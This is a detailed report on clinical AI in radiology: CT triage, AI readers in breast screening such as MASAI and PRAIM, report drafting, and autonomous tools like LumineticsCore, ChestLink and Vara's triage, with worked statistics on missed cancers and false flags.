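Early triage products looked for one condition. Aidoc now offers triage for 14 conditions from a single CT scan, according to Blake's *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (2026). The FDA has also cleared a2z-Omni-Triage for nine findings on scans of the abdomen and pelvis (Diagnostic Imaging, *Radiology Roundup of FDA News*, 2026).

Each additional condition gives the software another chance to raise a false flag. If each of *k* checks has the same specificity and their errors are independent:

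Share of healthy patients with at least one false flag = 1 − specificity^k

Aidoc claims a mean specificity of 98% for its 11 newly cleared conditions, but Blake notes that nobody has published an independent check of that figure. If all 14 checks reached 98%, about 25% of healthy patients would still get at least one false flag (1 − 0.98^14). With nine checks, about 17% would. These shares would be lower if errors cluster in the same scans, such as those blurred by movement, as they may. A buyer should ask the vendor what share of all scans get any flag, because that determines how far unflagged scans move down the reading list.

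Most flags for a rare condition may also be wrong. Innolitics summarises a test on 498 scans in which an Aidoc product for unexpected lung clots had a sensitivity of 91.7% and a specificity of 91.4%. At those rates, if 1% of a hospital's scans showed such a clot, 1,000 scans would produce about 9 correct flags and 85 false ones.

The conditions that a2z-Omni-Triage covers also differ in urgency. A perforated bowel can kill within days, while a broken tailbone rarely needs urgent treatment. If both get the same priority, a scan showing a broken tailbone could be read before one showing a perforation that the AI missed. The department should rank the conditions and switch off reordering for any that can safely wait.

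Patients with a condition that none of the tools is designed to detect can also face delays. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (2025) extends the queueing model to several tools on one list. In a simulation with four tools and nine conditions, the patients at risk of delay were those with subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain that none of the four tools targeted. An evaluation that counted only the targeted conditions would not have shown this risk.

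### Protecting patients without a flag

The department should set a maximum wait for unflagged scans, after which a scan moves to the front whatever the AI found. Otherwise, new flagged scans could keep moving ahead of an unflagged one all day. The limit has to be realistic. In the example of 40 scans, one radiologist can start only 24 in the first four hours, so no reading order could keep every wait below four hours. A second radiologist should therefore step in when a scan reaches the limit. The department could also alternate between flagged scans and the oldest unflagged ones. In the example, this would raise the average wait for flagged scans from 40 to 80 minutes, still much shorter than 195 minutes.

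The reading list should never label an unflagged scan "normal", "negative" or "low risk", or give it a green tick. The FDA's 2022 letter to health care providers, *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion*, warns that a scan without a flag may still show a clot and that some products do not check every artery in the brain. The FDA sent it because reports from practice suggested that providers might not know what the software was for. The list should also distinguish scans that the AI checked from those it could not process. In the Singapore study, for example, the system did not process X-rays taken from the side.

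Clinicians who receive an alert on their phones need a rule about what they may do before the formal reading. The alert can arrive before the full images are available on the hospital's system, and Innolitics describes one lung clot product's preview images as compressed, low-quality and unannotated. The FDA says nobody should rely on these alerts for diagnostic decisions, but stroke teams must act quickly. A radiologist quoted in Diagnostic Imaging's *FDA Issues Advisory on Use of AI and Machine Learning* suggests that any over-reliance may come from teams trying to do their best for the patient with little time.

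A workable rule is that an alert can start preparations but not treatment. The neurologist who receives it can call the radiologist, examine the patient and ask the thrombectomy team to get ready. Before anyone inserts a catheter or gives a drug because of the alert, a clinician qualified to interpret the scan must look at the full-quality images and record what they show. The rule should also require the neurologist to call the radiologist at once when a patient has stroke symptoms, such as being unable to move one arm, but no alert arrives.

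## Reading images alongside a clinician or as second reader

Breast screening offers the best evidence on AI that reads images with a clinician. In a large Swedish randomised trial, radiologists who used AI found more cancers with 44% fewer readings. Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between a normal screening result and the next round, did not rise by more than the trial's limit of 20%. Nobody yet knows whether screening this way prevents more deaths.

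### How many people see the image

Double reading is usual in European breast screening, while US clinics mostly rely on one reader. The review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* sorts the uses of AI in double reading into three groups: as an independent second reader, as triage to set how many people read each exam, and as a tool that marks the image but leaves every decision to people. The table divides these groups further and adds report drafting.

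| Arrangement | People who see each image | Who settles a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| AI marks or score on screen during the reading | One or two, as without AI | The reader, or the usual rule if there are two |
| AI result shown after the clinician's first reading | One or two, as without AI | The same reader, who keeps or changes her answer; then the usual rule |
| AI as independent second reader | One, plus arbitrators if she and the AI disagree | Human arbitrators |
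| AI as an extra reader after two people | Two, plus reviewers for cases that only the AI flags | Human reviewers |
| AI decides whether one or two people read | One for most patients, two for those with a high score | The reader, or a consensus meeting |
| AI drafts the report | Usually one | The radiologist who edits and signs it |

Suppose a mammogram shows a tiny lump near the chest wall that a radiologist would overlook. If the AI circles the lump from the start, she looks there first but may search the rest of the breast less carefully. If the circle appears only after she has passed the image as normal, she has completed her own search and can reconsider her decision. If the AI instead acts as an independent second reader, two arbitrators may have to choose between her "normal" and the AI's "recall".

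If an AI score determines how many people read a mammogram, a low score means only one radiologist reads it. She still makes the diagnosis, but the AI has removed the second reading that might have caught her mistake.

Two human readers are not always independent either. In the Swedish region where the MASAI trial took place, the second radiologist can see the first one's decision. In BreastScreen Norway, by contrast, neither radiologist knows the other's conclusion, according to the Norwegian Institute of Public Health's *AIMS Norway*.

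### The MASAI trial

The MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) trial randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish sites to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. In January 2026, Allegretto described it as the only randomised trial of its kind in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*.

In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe how an AI product called Transpara scored each mammogram in the AI group from 1 to 10. A score of 1 to 9 sent the mammogram to one radiologist, and a score of 10 sent it to two. About 92% of the women in the AI group had a single reading. Any radiologist could refer a difficult case to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decided together.

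The trial combined several of the arrangements in the table. Radiologists saw the score before and during the reading but were supposed to read the images before switching on the AI's marks, which were available for scores of 8 to 10. The investigators wanted the score to influence the radiologists and expected it to make them more cautious about recalling low-risk women and more alert when the risk was high.

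*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the workload and the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and Josefsson, 2026) reports the interval cancers. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Outcome | AI-supported screening | Double reading | AI compared with double reading |
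|---|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 | |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) | Ratio 1.29 (1.09 to 1.51) |
| False positives | 772 (1.5%) | 765 (1.4%) | Ratio 1.01 (0.91 to 1.11) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) | Ratio 0.88 (0.65 to 1.18) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% | Significantly higher |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% | No difference |
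| Readings, including consensus meetings | 61,248 | 109,692 | 44.2% fewer |

The radiologists used their own judgment alongside the AI's scores. They were told to recall women with the highest 1% of scores unless the finding was an obvious false positive, but they recalled only 38.9% of these women. If they had recalled everyone with a score of 10, the recall rate would have been at least 7.2% instead of 2.1%.

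### What non-inferiority means here

MASAI mainly tested whether AI-supported screening was non-inferior to double reading, which the investigators defined as resulting in at most 20% more interval cancers. Lång and colleagues say they weighed the number of interval cancers against the reading workload when setting this margin, so it reflects a judgment about how much extra risk the reduced workload could justify.

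The confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.65 to 1.18. Its upper end is below 1.20, so the result meets the test. But the confidence interval also includes 1, so the trial does not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. Per 100,000 women, the confidence interval is compatible with a change ranging from about 62 fewer interval cancers to 32 more, and the margin allowed 35 more.

The ecancer headline *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents a reduction as an established result. The AI group had fewer interval cancers of aggressive subtypes (43 against 59) and fewer large ones (38 against 48), but Gommers and colleagues give these counts only as a description.

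The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. If all the extra cancers would otherwise have caused symptoms within two years, interval cancers should have fallen by much more. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening round. Others might never have made the woman ill, in which case finding them is overdiagnosis, and treatment can only harm her.

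The types of cancer found give some reassurance about overdiagnosis. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, and each group had three low-grade in situ cancers, the kind most associated with overdiagnosis. However, the largest increase among invasive cancers was in the least aggressive grade (100 against 67). The next screening round should help show whether the extra cancers reflect earlier detection or overdiagnosis, because only earlier detection would leave fewer cancers to find in that round.

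Overdiagnosis also raises the sensitivity figures, because the investigators calculated sensitivity as the share of all known cancers that screening found, and harmless cancers found at screening count towards that share.

The trial did not report deaths from breast cancer. Interval cancers are a reasonable early measure because they tend to have a worse prognosis than cancers found at screening, but a result that allows for up to 18% more of them cannot show that fewer women will die. AJMC (2026) also notes that the trial covered one screening round, and radiologists may use the AI differently after several years.

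Before copying MASAI, a screening programme should compare its conditions with the trial's. All the reading took place at one unit, with one AI system and one make of mammography machine. Most of the radiologists were highly experienced, and only those with more than two years in breast imaging could read alone. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that many Swedish regions have already begun introducing the method.

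### What a 44% cut in readings is worth

Under double reading, 100,000 examinations need 200,000 readings. At the saving in MASAI, they would need about 112,000:

Readings = 100,000 × 2 × (1 − 0.442) = 111,600

The trial's own totals are slightly higher because they include consensus meetings. They come to about 207,000 readings per 100,000 women without AI and 115,000 with it.

The saving in hours is probably smaller than 44%, because MASAI removed second readings of mammograms with lower scores, which tend to be quick. In the German study described below, radiologists took a median of 16 seconds to read an examination that the AI had tagged as normal and 30 seconds for one without a tag. A service that plans staffing from the number of readings alone could end up short of radiologists.

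More recalls would also use some of the time saved. The recall rate in MASAI was 2.1% with AI and 1.9% without, a difference that could be due to chance. If it is real, about 150 more women per 100,000 would come back for further tests.

### PRAIM and the problem of choice

The German study PRAIM was much larger than MASAI, but it was not randomised. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) analysed data from 461,818 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read every mammogram, and each could choose for each examination whether to use Vara's AI viewer. A woman was in the AI group if at least one of her radiologists used it. Some of the researchers worked for Vara.

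The viewer tagged more than half of the examinations as "normal" in the reading list. It also had a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5%. If a radiologist judged one of these examinations to be unsuspicious, an alert marked the suspicious area, and she could either change her decision or reject the alert. The safety net therefore showed the AI's finding only after a first reading, but the normal tag was visible beforehand.

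After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6% (plausible range 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was slightly lower with AI, at 37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3 without it, but that difference could be due to chance.

Radiologists found some of the extra cancers through safety-net alerts. They saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. They rejected the other 1,156, and only longer follow-up can show how many of those women had cancer.

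The radiologists' choice of viewer depended on the AI's result, which weakens the study. Some used Vara's viewer to read the examinations tagged as normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because Vara's viewer at first lacked a zoom function that they wanted for suspicious images. The control group therefore received more than its share of difficult cases. Eisemann and colleagues call this a severe selection bias and had to change their analysis plan because of it.

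They corrected for it by giving the most weight to examinations that were about as likely to be read with AI as without it, based on which radiologists read them and whether the AI had tagged them as normal. The correction changed the results a lot. Before the correction, the detection rate was 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without, and the recall rate was higher with AI, not lower.

The correction could not account for anything a radiologist noticed in an image before she chose a viewer. To check for leftover bias, the researchers repeated the analysis with a placebo in place of the AI and found an average effect of 0.8%. This low average is reassuring, but the plausible range reached 11.6%, well over half the reported benefit.

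Most of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that has not spread into the surrounding tissue and may never do so. Its detection rate rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000, while that of invasive cancers rose only from 4.8 to 5.2, an increase that could be due to chance. The concern about overdiagnosis is therefore greater than in MASAI, and Eisemann and colleagues had no data on interval cancers.

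### AI as an extra reader

An AI can also read images after two people have read them, as an extra check. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports on GEMINI, a British study that used AI this way for 10,889 women in the Aberdeen area in 2023. The AI flagged 1,345 women whom the ordinary double reading had not recalled. Human reviewers looked at their mammograms again and recalled 55 of the women, 11 of whom had cancer.

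Routine screening had found 106 cancers, and the AI helped to find 11 more, an increase of about 10%. Reviewers had to look at 122 flagged cases for each extra cancer, but 63% of the reviews took 30 seconds or less. In four of the 11 cases, arbitrators had decided against recall before the AI's result was available, and the AI's flag gave them a reason to look again.

de Vries and colleagues also report that AI could reduce the workload by up to 31% while keeping the extra cancers. That figure comes from a simulation in which AI replaced some second readings, so it cannot show how radiologists would behave if they knew that no colleague would read after them. Some of the researchers worked for the company that made the AI.

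An IT error kept images from 4,992 women from reaching the AI, and the AI could not process images from another 1,260 because they fell outside its intended use.

An earlier Hungarian rollout that also used AI as an extra reader found 0.7 to 1.6 additional cancers per 1,000 women (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023, *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection*). A German study sent every mammogram with an AI score of 10 to a consensus conference, even if both radiologists thought it was normal (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026, *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*). Such a rule needs a carefully chosen threshold, since every false flag takes up the time of several specialists.

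### AI as an independent second reader

AI used as an independent second reader saves more work than AI that reads alongside a clinician, because it replaces a person. It also leads to more arbitration, in which, in British screening, further readers decide whether to recall a woman. Some centres send only disagreements to arbitration, while others send every case that either reader wants to recall.

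In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) tested the whole process on past mammograms from 45,602 women at two London centres. They replaced the original second reader's decision with one from Google's AI, and 22 readers then worked in pairs to arbitrate the cases. The researchers already knew which women had developed cancer in the following 39 months.

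| Measure | Two human readers | One human and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity after arbitration | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Specificity after arbitration | 96.5% | 96.8% |
| Arbitrations at the centre that reviews disagreements | 891 | 2,158 |
| Arbitrations at the centre that reviews every recall | 2,558 | 3,125 |

Sensitivity is low in both columns because it counts cancers that appeared up to three years later. The AI arrangement was non-inferior on both measures of accuracy. Human screen readings fell by 46% after allowing for cases the AI could not process, but arbitrations rose by 142% at one centre and 22% at the other. The net saving in reading time would be about 40% if an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading.

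Arbitrators mostly overruled the AI's most valuable detections. Before arbitration, a human reader and the AI together had flagged 32.4% of interval cancers, twice the share flagged by two human readers. After arbitration, the shares were 8.8% for the human and AI and 5.9% for two humans. In all, the arbitrators overruled 93 correct AI recalls, including 28 for interval cancers and 52 for cancers found at the next screening round.

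The arbitrators had some reason to doubt the AI, which had marked the wrong place for 36 of the 84 cancers whose location was known. Arbitration also prevented roughly 3,900 needless recalls in the AI arrangement, though it missed about 120 chances to catch a cancer. But in 24 cases the AI had marked only the cancer, and the arbitrators still decided against recall. A better explanation of each mark might have changed some of those decisions.

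No patient's care depended on this study, so the readers may have arbitrated differently than they would in practice. The Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study tested a similar arrangement in live screening. According to de Vries and colleagues, one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists and recalled 4% fewer women. AuntMinnie's *Breast AI comparable to radiologist double reading* reports that the AI alone found 246 cancers, while triple reading found 269.

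In Europe, the product's certificate has to cover independent reading. Vara (2025) announced that its AI received such a certificate on 15 October 2025 and that no other AI on the market was authorised for this role. It obtained a separate certificate in 2026 for reporting some mammograms with no radiologist. Vara says PRAIM made the 2025 approval possible, but PRAIM did not test the AI as an independent reader, because two radiologists read every mammogram. A programme that wants to replace a reader should therefore ask Vara for results from one radiologist plus AI, including arbitration.

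### What a second human adds, and what the AI does not replace

A second human reader finds few extra cancers. Lång and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, or about one extra cancer for every 2,300 second readings. This is why programmes short of radiologists are interested in replacing the second reader.

The value of a second reading depends on how often the two readers miss the same cancers. If *m₁* and *m₂* are the shares of cancers that each reader misses and *r* is the correlation between their misses:

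Share that both miss = m₁ × m₂ + r × √[m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂)]

Suppose two readers each miss 20 of 100 cancers. If their misses are independent (*r* = 0), they have only 4 misses in common, so the second reader finds 16 of the 20 cancers the first reader missed. At a correlation of 0.5, they have 12 misses in common, so the second reader finds 8. At a correlation of 1, they miss the same 20, so the second reader finds none.

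A more accurate second reader can therefore be a worse choice. Suppose an AI misses 15 of 100 cancers, and its misses correlate at 0.7 with the first radiologist's. Together they would miss 13. If the second reader were instead a human who misses 20, with a correlation of 0.4, the pair would miss about 10. These figures are invented, but a programme can calculate its own from past mammograms if it knows which women later had cancer.

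Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, simulated replacing one of two human readers with Google's AI on 115,973 past mammograms. Before arbitration, the human and AI found 231 cancers that two humans had missed, but missed 40 that two humans had found. Although the total improved, those 40 women would have been better off with two human readers.

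A second reader cannot detect a cancer that does not show on the image. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Swiss radiologists re-examined the mammograms of women with interval cancers and saw nothing abnormal in 68.9% of cases. Replacing a human reader with AI, or adding a third reader, can therefore affect only the remaining 31.1%.

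How the AI's result is displayed can also make the readers' errors more alike. If a radiologist sees a low score before she opens a mammogram, she may search it less carefully and so be more likely to miss whatever the AI missed. MASAI's good results suggest that any such harm in that trial did not outweigh the benefits. Her reading is independent only if the software hides its score until she has recorded her decision.

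The second human also does some work that an image score does not cover:

- Comparison with earlier mammograms. In GEMINI, this was the reason for rejecting more than half of the AI flags that did not lead to recall, because the marked area had not changed. Some AI products now analyse earlier images too.
- Attention to symptoms. In MASAI, 169 of the women recalled in the AI group came back because of symptoms they had reported, such as a lump.
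- Reading what the AI cannot process. Google's AI excluded 8.7% of the cases in the London arbitration study, including women with implants, and each of these still needs two people.

Replacing readers with AI may also move work from one profession to another. Kelly and colleagues point out that radiographers at some British centres read mammograms but do not arbitrate. Replacing readers there could free up radiographers but give radiologists, who may be in shorter supply, more work.

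The AI's recall threshold also needs local adjustment. Kelly and colleagues ran the AI silently at 12 screening sites across two services. It initially flagged 11.3% of women for recall at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. Most of the extra flags would have gone to arbitration, so the team had to raise the threshold.

Two further trials should give better evidence on replacing a reader with AI. AIMS Norway is a randomized comparison of AI plus radiologists with independent double reading. In Britain, nearly 700,000 women are due to take part in a trial of whether one specialist is enough for most mammograms, according to NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*, and a specialist will still see every scan.

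### Why chest X-rays are different

Results from breast screening do not transfer easily to chest X-rays. A screening mammogram leads to one decision, whether to recall the woman, so software can immediately detect when two readers disagree. A chest X-ray can show dozens of problems, and usually only one person reads it. If the AI marks a faint shadow that the report does not mention, someone has to decide whether that counts as a disagreement, and there is often no arbitrator.

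In the LungIMPACT trial described earlier, the AI's findings differed from the report on 30% of X-rays, usually in ways that needed no action. 9.4% of mammograms went to arbitration at the London centre that reviewed only disagreements between a human and the AI. A hospital that applied the breast screening rule to chest X-rays would need about three times as many arbitrations per image.

But if the original reader settles every disagreement, some cancers may be missed. In that trial, 53 cancer patients had X-rays that the AI had marked but the report called normal. A compromise would be to send only certain disagreements to another reader, such as when the AI marks a possible lung nodule that the report does not mention.

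An AI can have high sensitivity and still flag too many chest X-rays to be a useful second reader. The review *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* reports an average sensitivity of 97.8% for AI that identifies normal X-rays, compared with 53.6% to 95.5% for radiologists, depending on their experience and the disease. But the AI in these studies classified only 42.3% of X-rays as normal on average. As a second reader at the same threshold, it would flag more than half of them.

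### Drafting the radiology report

AI that drafts a report gives the radiologist much more to check than AI that marks an image. A mark shows only that one spot may be abnormal, while a draft for a chest X-ray might describe the heart, lungs, bones and any tubes, most of them as normal. As with consultation notes, small error rates add up. If each of ten statements is 99% likely to be right and errors are independent, about 10% of drafts will contain at least one error.

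A draft's most dangerous errors are calling something normal when it isn't and omitting a finding. "No fracture" reads the same whether or not there is a broken rib. The radiologist can find the error only by examining the ribs herself, and if she does that for every statement, the draft saves her little more than typing. The primary care doctors who sent AI-drafted messages with planted errors had the same difficulty, since nothing in the text showed where the errors were.

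No report-drafting product in this group has FDA clearance yet. The two chest X-ray tools described earlier, Cognita's and Aidoc's First Read, have only breakthrough designations. Aidoc announced its designation in June, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). Harrison.Rad 2, a model that compares current images with earlier scans and the patient's history, also has a breakthrough designation.

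An FDA breakthrough designation concerns how the agency reviews a device and does not mean the device has been cleared, so a hospital that sees "FDA breakthrough" in a sales presentation should ask for the clearance number.

The published claims about these products are also hard to interpret. In *FDA Fast-Tracks AI Radiology Report Drafts*, Yesil (2026) reports that Harrison.Rad 2 cut reporting times by 49% in preliminary reader studies and identified 63% of the abnormalities that radiologists had missed without it. The 63% figure does not show how many of those abnormalities radiologists would accept in a draft, or how many false findings the drafts contained. Yesil, a doctor who writes about medical AI, warns that such studies cannot show that patients do better.

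A hospital in a trial of report drafting should have radiologists look at the image and note their main findings before they open the draft. This gives up some of the time saving, but it keeps their reading independent and records when they changed their minds after seeing the draft, so the hospital can check whether those changes were right. The hospital should also compare final reports written with and without drafts for missed findings, because a shorter reporting time could come from less time examining the image rather than less typing.

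## Uses in which no clinician reviews every case

Three products can give a patient a normal result without a clinician reading the image. One tests the eyes of people with diabetes, one reads chest X-rays, and one reads screening mammograms. The eye test has the best evidence. The main study behind the mammography product tested a different way of using it, and no screening programme is reported to have adopted it.

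| | LumineticsCore (formerly IDx-DR) | ChestLink | Vara's autonomous triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | Adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy | Patients having a chest X-ray | Women in organised breast screening |
| What the AI concludes alone | Whether there is more than mild diabetic retinopathy | That an X-ray shows no abnormality | That a mammogram is clearly normal |
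| What goes to a clinician | Positive results, and patients whose photographs it cannot grade | Every other X-ray | Every other mammogram, read by at least one radiologist |
| Authorisation | FDA, 2018; EU, Class IIa | EU, Class IIb, 2022 | EU, Class IIb, September 2026 |
| Reported use | Over 1,000 clinics, according to the manufacturer | Includes health checks at a Lithuanian clinic, where a radiologist must still sign | No programme named |

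### LumineticsCore: diabetic eye disease

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the retina that can cause blindness. IDx-DR (renamed LumineticsCore, according to *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI*) checks for cases that are worse than mild. Staff at a primary care office take two photographs of each eye, and the software returns a positive result, a negative result or a message that the image quality is too poor.

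According to the FDA's documents, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, physicians should review the results and advise patients about referral, but they do not have to interpret the images.

Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested the software at 10 primary care sites. At least one author was affiliated with IDx, the company that made it. The staff who took the photographs had no experience of eye imaging and received four hours of training. Professional photographers then took more detailed images of the same eyes, which a specialist centre graded.

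The two results could be compared for 819 of the 900 people enrolled. Of these, 198 had more than mild retinopathy, and the software flagged 173 of them. Adjusted for how the trial recruited participants, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity 90.7%, above the minimum targets of 85% and 82.5%. The software missed 25 people, so about one in 23 of those with a negative result had more than mild retinopathy. It did better on sight-threatening retinopathy, flagging 47 of the 51 people who had it.

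These figures leave out 33 people whose photographs the software could not grade, 10 of whom had the disease. A clinic that treated "no result" as a negative result would miss the disease in patients like those 10. In its warnings, the FDA calls for an immediate retest or a referral when the software gives no result.

Poor photographs can be much more common outside the trial. In *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026) got no result for 320 of 875 patients (37%) at a German diabetes hospital. The study did not allow a second attempt after the software rejected an image, or eye drops to widen the pupils, which 24% of participants in the earlier trial had needed. Many patients also fell outside the FDA's indication, including children and people already treated for retinopathy.

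Among patients for whom the software gave a result, it rated the disease less severe than an ophthalmologist did in 4.8% and more severe in 41%. Some of these overestimates, such as "mild" instead of "none", would not lead to a referral under the FDA's indication.

Measured accuracy also depends on the grading standard. In a Dutch study described in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 91% under one set of criteria for retinopathy that needs referral and 68% under another.

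### ChestLink: normal chest X-rays

ChestLink comes from Oxipit, a Lithuanian company that the imaging firm Sectra bought in April 2026, according to Sectra's *Oxipit*. The software reports an X-ray only if its confidence that the image shows no abnormality is high. According to Oxipit's *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?*, the company limits the software to these X-rays because radiologists often disagree about subtle abnormalities and because the software analyses the image without the patient's history.

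*Using artificial intelligence to detect chest X-rays with no significant findings* (2022) reports a test on 9,579 X-rays from Finnish primary care, using software that Oxipit (2022) identifies as ChestLink. The software correctly classed 1,692 X-rays as normal, or 17.7% of the total. It also classed nine abnormal X-rays as normal, none of them critical. Four showed a slightly enlarged heart, four showed slightly cloudy areas in the lungs and one showed a little fluid around a lung.

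Plesner, Müller and colleagues, in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, tested a commercial tool, which Morton (2023) identifies as ChestLink in *AI autonomous reporting could improve workflows*, on X-rays of 1,529 patients from four Danish hospitals. The AI detected 99.1% of abnormal X-rays, while the radiologists' original reports identified 72.3%. For critical abnormalities, the figures were 99.8% and 93.5%. The radiologists' figures may be lower partly because they chose to leave harmless findings out of their reports, while the study counted even unremarkable findings as abnormal.

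In the Danish study, the AI had a sensitivity of 99.1%, but 10 of the 130 X-rays it classed as normal were abnormal, or one in 13. Only one of those 10 errors was critical. In the Finnish study, nine of the 1,701 X-rays classed as normal were abnormal, or about one in 189. The Danish patients were more likely to have an abnormality, and the two studies defined abnormality differently.

According to RSNA's *AI Accurately Identifies Normal and Abnormal Chest X-Rays*, the Danish hospitals could have finalized only 7.8% of all their chest X-rays, and 11.6% of those from outpatients, without a clinician's review.

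The share of X-rays an AI can close also depends on its operating point. AuntMinnie's *Can AI help rule out ‘unremarkable’ chest x-rays?* describes a test of another AI tool. At one setting, the tool could close 24.5% of unremarkable X-rays while missing 0.1% of remarkable ones. At another, it could close 52.7% but missed 2%.

All these studies compared the AI with reports or expert readings of existing X-rays. They did not test what happens to patients when the AI's report is the only one.

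*Transforming radiology workflows*, a case study by the company Oxipit, says that ChestLink could close 15 to 20% of chest X-rays at Leiden University Medical Centre in the Netherlands. The hospital has not let the software do so unsupervised because it believes Dutch law and the EU AI Act require a physician to validate each result. In another Oxipit case study, *Embracing AI for efficient chest X-ray reporting and quality assurance*, a clinic in Lithuania says the software clears about 80% of X-rays from occupational health checks, and the examining doctor can proceed at once. Payment rules there still require a radiologist to sign every report.

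### Vara's autonomous triage and ATMON

Vara announced its certificate on 2 September 2026. Its press release, published as VI Partners' *Vara receives world-first CE certification for autonomous AI in breast cancer screening* (2026), limits the use to organised population screening, which excludes a woman who goes to a clinic with a lump. The AI may close normal cases but may not diagnose cancer on its own. In countries that use double reading, programmes need to decide whether one radiologist or two will read the remaining mammograms, since the certificate requires only one.

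The evidence for this use is thin. The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* points out that PRAIM, the study Vara cites, did not test autonomous triage. MedTech Dive reports that Vara funded PRAIM. Vara's press release does not give the share of mammograms the AI would close or the number of cancers among them, and the company has not named the notified body that assessed the product.

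Vara credits the certificate largely to its monitoring system, ATMON (Autonomous-Triage Monitoring). According to the company, ATMON sets each site's operating point and then tracks:

- whether the operating point has moved;
- changes in mammography equipment;
- the health of the computer system;
- daily performance signals;
- cancer detection and recall rates.

If these signals move outside set limits, ATMON returns the site to full reading by radiologists. Vara says the system draws on seven years of monitoring every case its AI has processed. These are all the company's claims. Its announcement doesn't state the limits or report any test of how quickly ATMON detects a fault, so a programme should ask for both.

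National guidelines still determine whether a programme may use autonomous triage. Vara says the certificate gives guideline writers something to assess and allows broader prospective research. The press reports on the certificate name no programme that has adopted autonomous triage.

### Cancers that nobody reads

Suppose a programme screens 100,000 women, 600 of whom have a cancer that will come to light at screening or before the next round. The AI closes half of the mammograms, and 2% of the cancers are among them:

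Cancers closed unread = 600 × 0.02 = 12

That is 12 cancers in 50,000 closed mammograms, or one in about 4,200. These are illustrative figures, not results for Vara's product.

To judge this number, the programme needs to know how many cancers its radiologists miss. In the MASAI trial, double reading found 73.8% of known cancers. At that rate, two radiologists reading every mammogram would miss about 157 of the 600 cancers.

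The fair comparison is between the total number of cancers missed with and without the AI, and its result depends on how many of the 12 the radiologists would have found. Comparing 12 with 157 is wrong because radiologists will also miss some of the 588 cancers the AI sends them.

| Of the 12 closed cancers, radiologists would have found | Extra cancers missed because of the AI | Total missed |
|---|---|---|
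| All 12 | 12 | 169 |
| 9, about the same share as for other cancers | 9 | 166 |
| 3, because these cancers are unusually hard to see | 3 | 160 |

The table assumes that two radiologists still read each of the other mammograms, as accurately as before. If they used the time saved to find 10 more cancers, the programme would find more cancers overall than before in the last two rows. If only one radiologist read each remaining mammogram, the number of cancers found could fall by far more than 12.

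A programme can estimate these numbers from past mammograms by counting the cancers in cases the AI would have closed and checking which of them the original readers found. It needs a large set of mammograms, because if the AI would have closed 12 of 600 cancer cases, the true figure could plausibly be from about 6 to 21.

In this example, tracking cancer detection rates, as ATMON does, could also fail to reveal a fault. Two radiologists would find about 443 cancers without the AI. If a fault doubled the number of cancers in the mammograms the AI closes from 12 to 24, the number found would fall by at most another 12, while chance alone could move it by about 40 in either direction. The share of mammograms the AI closes would be a faster signal. If it jumped from 50% to 60% the day after a new machine arrived, the site could stop the AI from closing mammograms before anyone had counted a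 missed cancer.

### Arguments for leaving the clinician out

The most common argument for not having a clinician review every case is the shortage of staff. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) puts the UK's shortfall of radiologists at 30% and reports that an estimated 330,000 X-rays have waited more than 30 days for a report.

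For chest X-rays, though, the saving may be modest. Leiden takes about 23,000 a year and spends three to four minutes reporting each one. Closing 15 to 20% of them would save roughly 170 to 310 hours, less than a fifth of a full-time post of 1,600 hours. A higher share of the remaining cases would also be difficult, which Nash and colleagues warn could tire radiologists and lead to errors. The saving could be much larger in breast screening, where nearly all images are normal. In the example above, it would be 100,000 of 200,000 readings.

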